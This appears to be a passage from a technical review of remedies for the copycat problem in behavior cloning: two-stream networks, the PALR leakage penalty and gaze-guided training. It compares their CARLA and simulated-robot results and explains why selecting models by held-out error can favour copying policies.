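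In closed loop, without a speed reading, the two-stream network completed 52.0 routes on average in the dense traffic of the training town, against 34.1 for ordinary cloning. It also did better in lighter traffic, new weather and a new town. But in a control experiment, Chuang and colleagues retrained the memory stream to predict the previous action, the information they wanted to keep out, and the network still completed 47.0 routes. Most of the gain over ordinary cloning therefore seems to come from splitting the network rather than from predicting the change. The differences are uncertain, with standard deviations of 2 to 8 routes across three training runs.

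Neither stream was enough by itself. Policies that used only the memory stream failed on every route, and a policy that used only the current image completed 13.1.

### Penalizing what the features reveal

The adversary that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020 removes the previous action from the features by training a second network to find it. In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, kept the aim but replaced the contest between two networks with a penalty that they can compute directly:

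$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \alpha \cdot \text{HSCIC}(\varphi_t,\, a_{t-1} \mid a_t)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the ordinary cloning loss, $\varphi_t$ is the features computed from the history, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. HSCIC measures the statistical dependence between two quantities once a third is known. For example, among frames where the driver is now pressing the throttle, it measures whether the features still distinguish those where the driver was braking a moment before. With suitable settings, it is zero only if the features do not distinguish them. Seo and colleagues call the method Past Action Leakage Regularization (PALR).

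The penalty can suppress information the policy needs, because it targets anything that reveals the previous action beyond what the current action already reveals. For example, if a driver is pressing the throttle and the car is still stationary, the driver was almost certainly braking just before. A feature that records the car's speed therefore reveals the previous action, and a strong enough penalty would suppress it. Results on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, are consistent with this concern. Strengthening the penalty steadily reduced the leakage, but the strength with the least leakage did not give the highest score.

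Seo and colleagues tested PALR on four simulated robots, each with histories of two and four steps, and on a lane-following task in CARLA. PALR had the highest average score in all nine settings. The gain over ordinary cloning ranged from 0.2 points on Ant with four steps (64.4 to 64.6, on a scale from 0 to 100) to 26.8 points on Walker2d with two steps (53.0 to 79.8).

They also report that cloned policies with more leakage scored lower. They obtained these policies by varying the amount of training data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. More data could have separately reduced the leakage and improved the control, so this correlation doesn't show that leakage caused the low scores.

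### Training a policy to look where the expert looks

Another method uses people's gaze to decide which information to keep. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked players' eyes during 1,160 minutes of Atari games. For each frame, they built a map of where the player was looking, with somewhat fainter traces of where the player had just looked and was about to look. An extra loss term penalizes differences between this map and the parts of the image where the network's last image-processing layer is most active. The trained policy runs without an eye tracker. The method assumes that experts look at what causes their actions rather than at things that merely accompany them.

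Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the gaze term by displaying the previous action on the screen, a method from de Haan and colleagues. In 15 games with this display, the gaze term raised the score by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning. Without the display, it raised the score by 13.0%, so some of the benefit was unrelated to copying.

The gaze-trained policy still relied on the previous action. In the published results, displaying that action lowered ordinary cloning's score by an average of 30% across the games and the gaze-trained policy's score by 22%, so the gaze term prevented only about a quarter of the average loss. In DemonAttack, the losses were nearly the same, at 64% and 61%.

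In CARLA, the method improved the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on new combinations of weather and lighting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design it for the copycat problem over time. A gaze map can steer a network away from a symbol in the corner of the screen, but a driver looks at the same traffic light before and after it changes. Successive images of that light and the road around it still show that the car has been standing still.

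### The same methods on other benchmarks

Each of these methods improved on ordinary cloning in its inventors' tests. Later researchers reran earlier methods, so we can also see how well the gains transfer. The table gives average results in CARLA. The first three columns of figures are success rates in dense traffic, and the last is a score from 0 to 100 for following a lane. A dash means the researchers did not report the method.

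| Method | Wen and colleagues, with speed | Wen and colleagues, without speed | Chuang and colleagues, without speed | Seo and colleagues, lane following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 | – |
| Ordinary cloning with history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 | 52.5 |
| History dropout | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 | – |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 66.6 |
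| Two streams, predicting the change | – | – | 52.0 | 25.3 |
| PALR | – | – | – | 72.9 |

Keyframe weighting beat ordinary cloning in every column. The two-stream network ranked first in Chuang and colleagues' test but last in Seo and colleagues'. On the simulated robots, which received joint positions and angles instead of images, Seo and colleagues found that the two-stream network did worse than ordinary cloning in all eight settings and keyframe weighting did worse in seven. They attribute the two-stream network's results to its lack of an explicit penalty for depending on the previous action. Keyframe weighting also lacks this penalty but did much better in lane following, so other differences must matter too. For example, Seo and colleagues used an image network without training it further, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

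Ordinary cloning had a success rate of 25.7% in Wen and colleagues' test without the speed and 34.1% in Chuang and colleagues' closely matched test. That difference of about 8 points is as large as some of the gains credited to the remedies.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that no remedy works for every task. With keyframe weighting, Lee's drone still copied its last command, and past-token prediction helped Sobol Mark and colleagues' robots in only some of their tasks. Tasks differ in how much the right action depends on the past, so a remedy that prevents harmful copying in one task can remove memory that another task needs.

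### Choosing among the methods by held-out error

An engineer who trains several of these policies might keep the one with the lowest error on held-out recordings. In the 1,000-frame example, that would be the copier, which has an average error of 0.010, compared with 0.022 for the policy that drives well. Held-out error normally counts every frame equally, so choosing a policy this way restores the preference for copying that the weights were meant to remove.

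Choosing a model by overall accuracy would have picked the worse policy in several of the studies above. The game agent trained with the ordinary loss had higher overall accuracy but did worse in all three kinds of task. On Hopper, ordinary cloning was more accurate overall but earned less reward than training with the adversary. In CARLA with the speed reading, keyframe weighting lowered the error where the action changed but raised it slightly elsewhere. Because changes are few, the overall error rose a little even though the policy drove better.

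The ranking is not always reversed. In CARLA without the speed reading, the weighted policy had the lowest error in frames where the action changed, in other frames, and overall. It even fit the training data better than the policy trained to minimize the unweighted error. Wen and colleagues suggest that the weights may have kept training from settling on an easy shortcut. A high error does not indicate a better policy either, since the drone policy with the highest held-out error flew no better than the others.

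The same difficulty applies to choosing a method's settings. Seo and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty by running the policies and comparing their scores, and report that all the methods they compared were sensitive to this choice. An engineer who has only recordings can't run the policies. Choosing the strength by held-out error would tend to give a weak penalty, while choosing it by the leakage measure would give one so strong that the policy loses information it needs. Seo and colleagues leave choosing the strength from recordings alone to future work.
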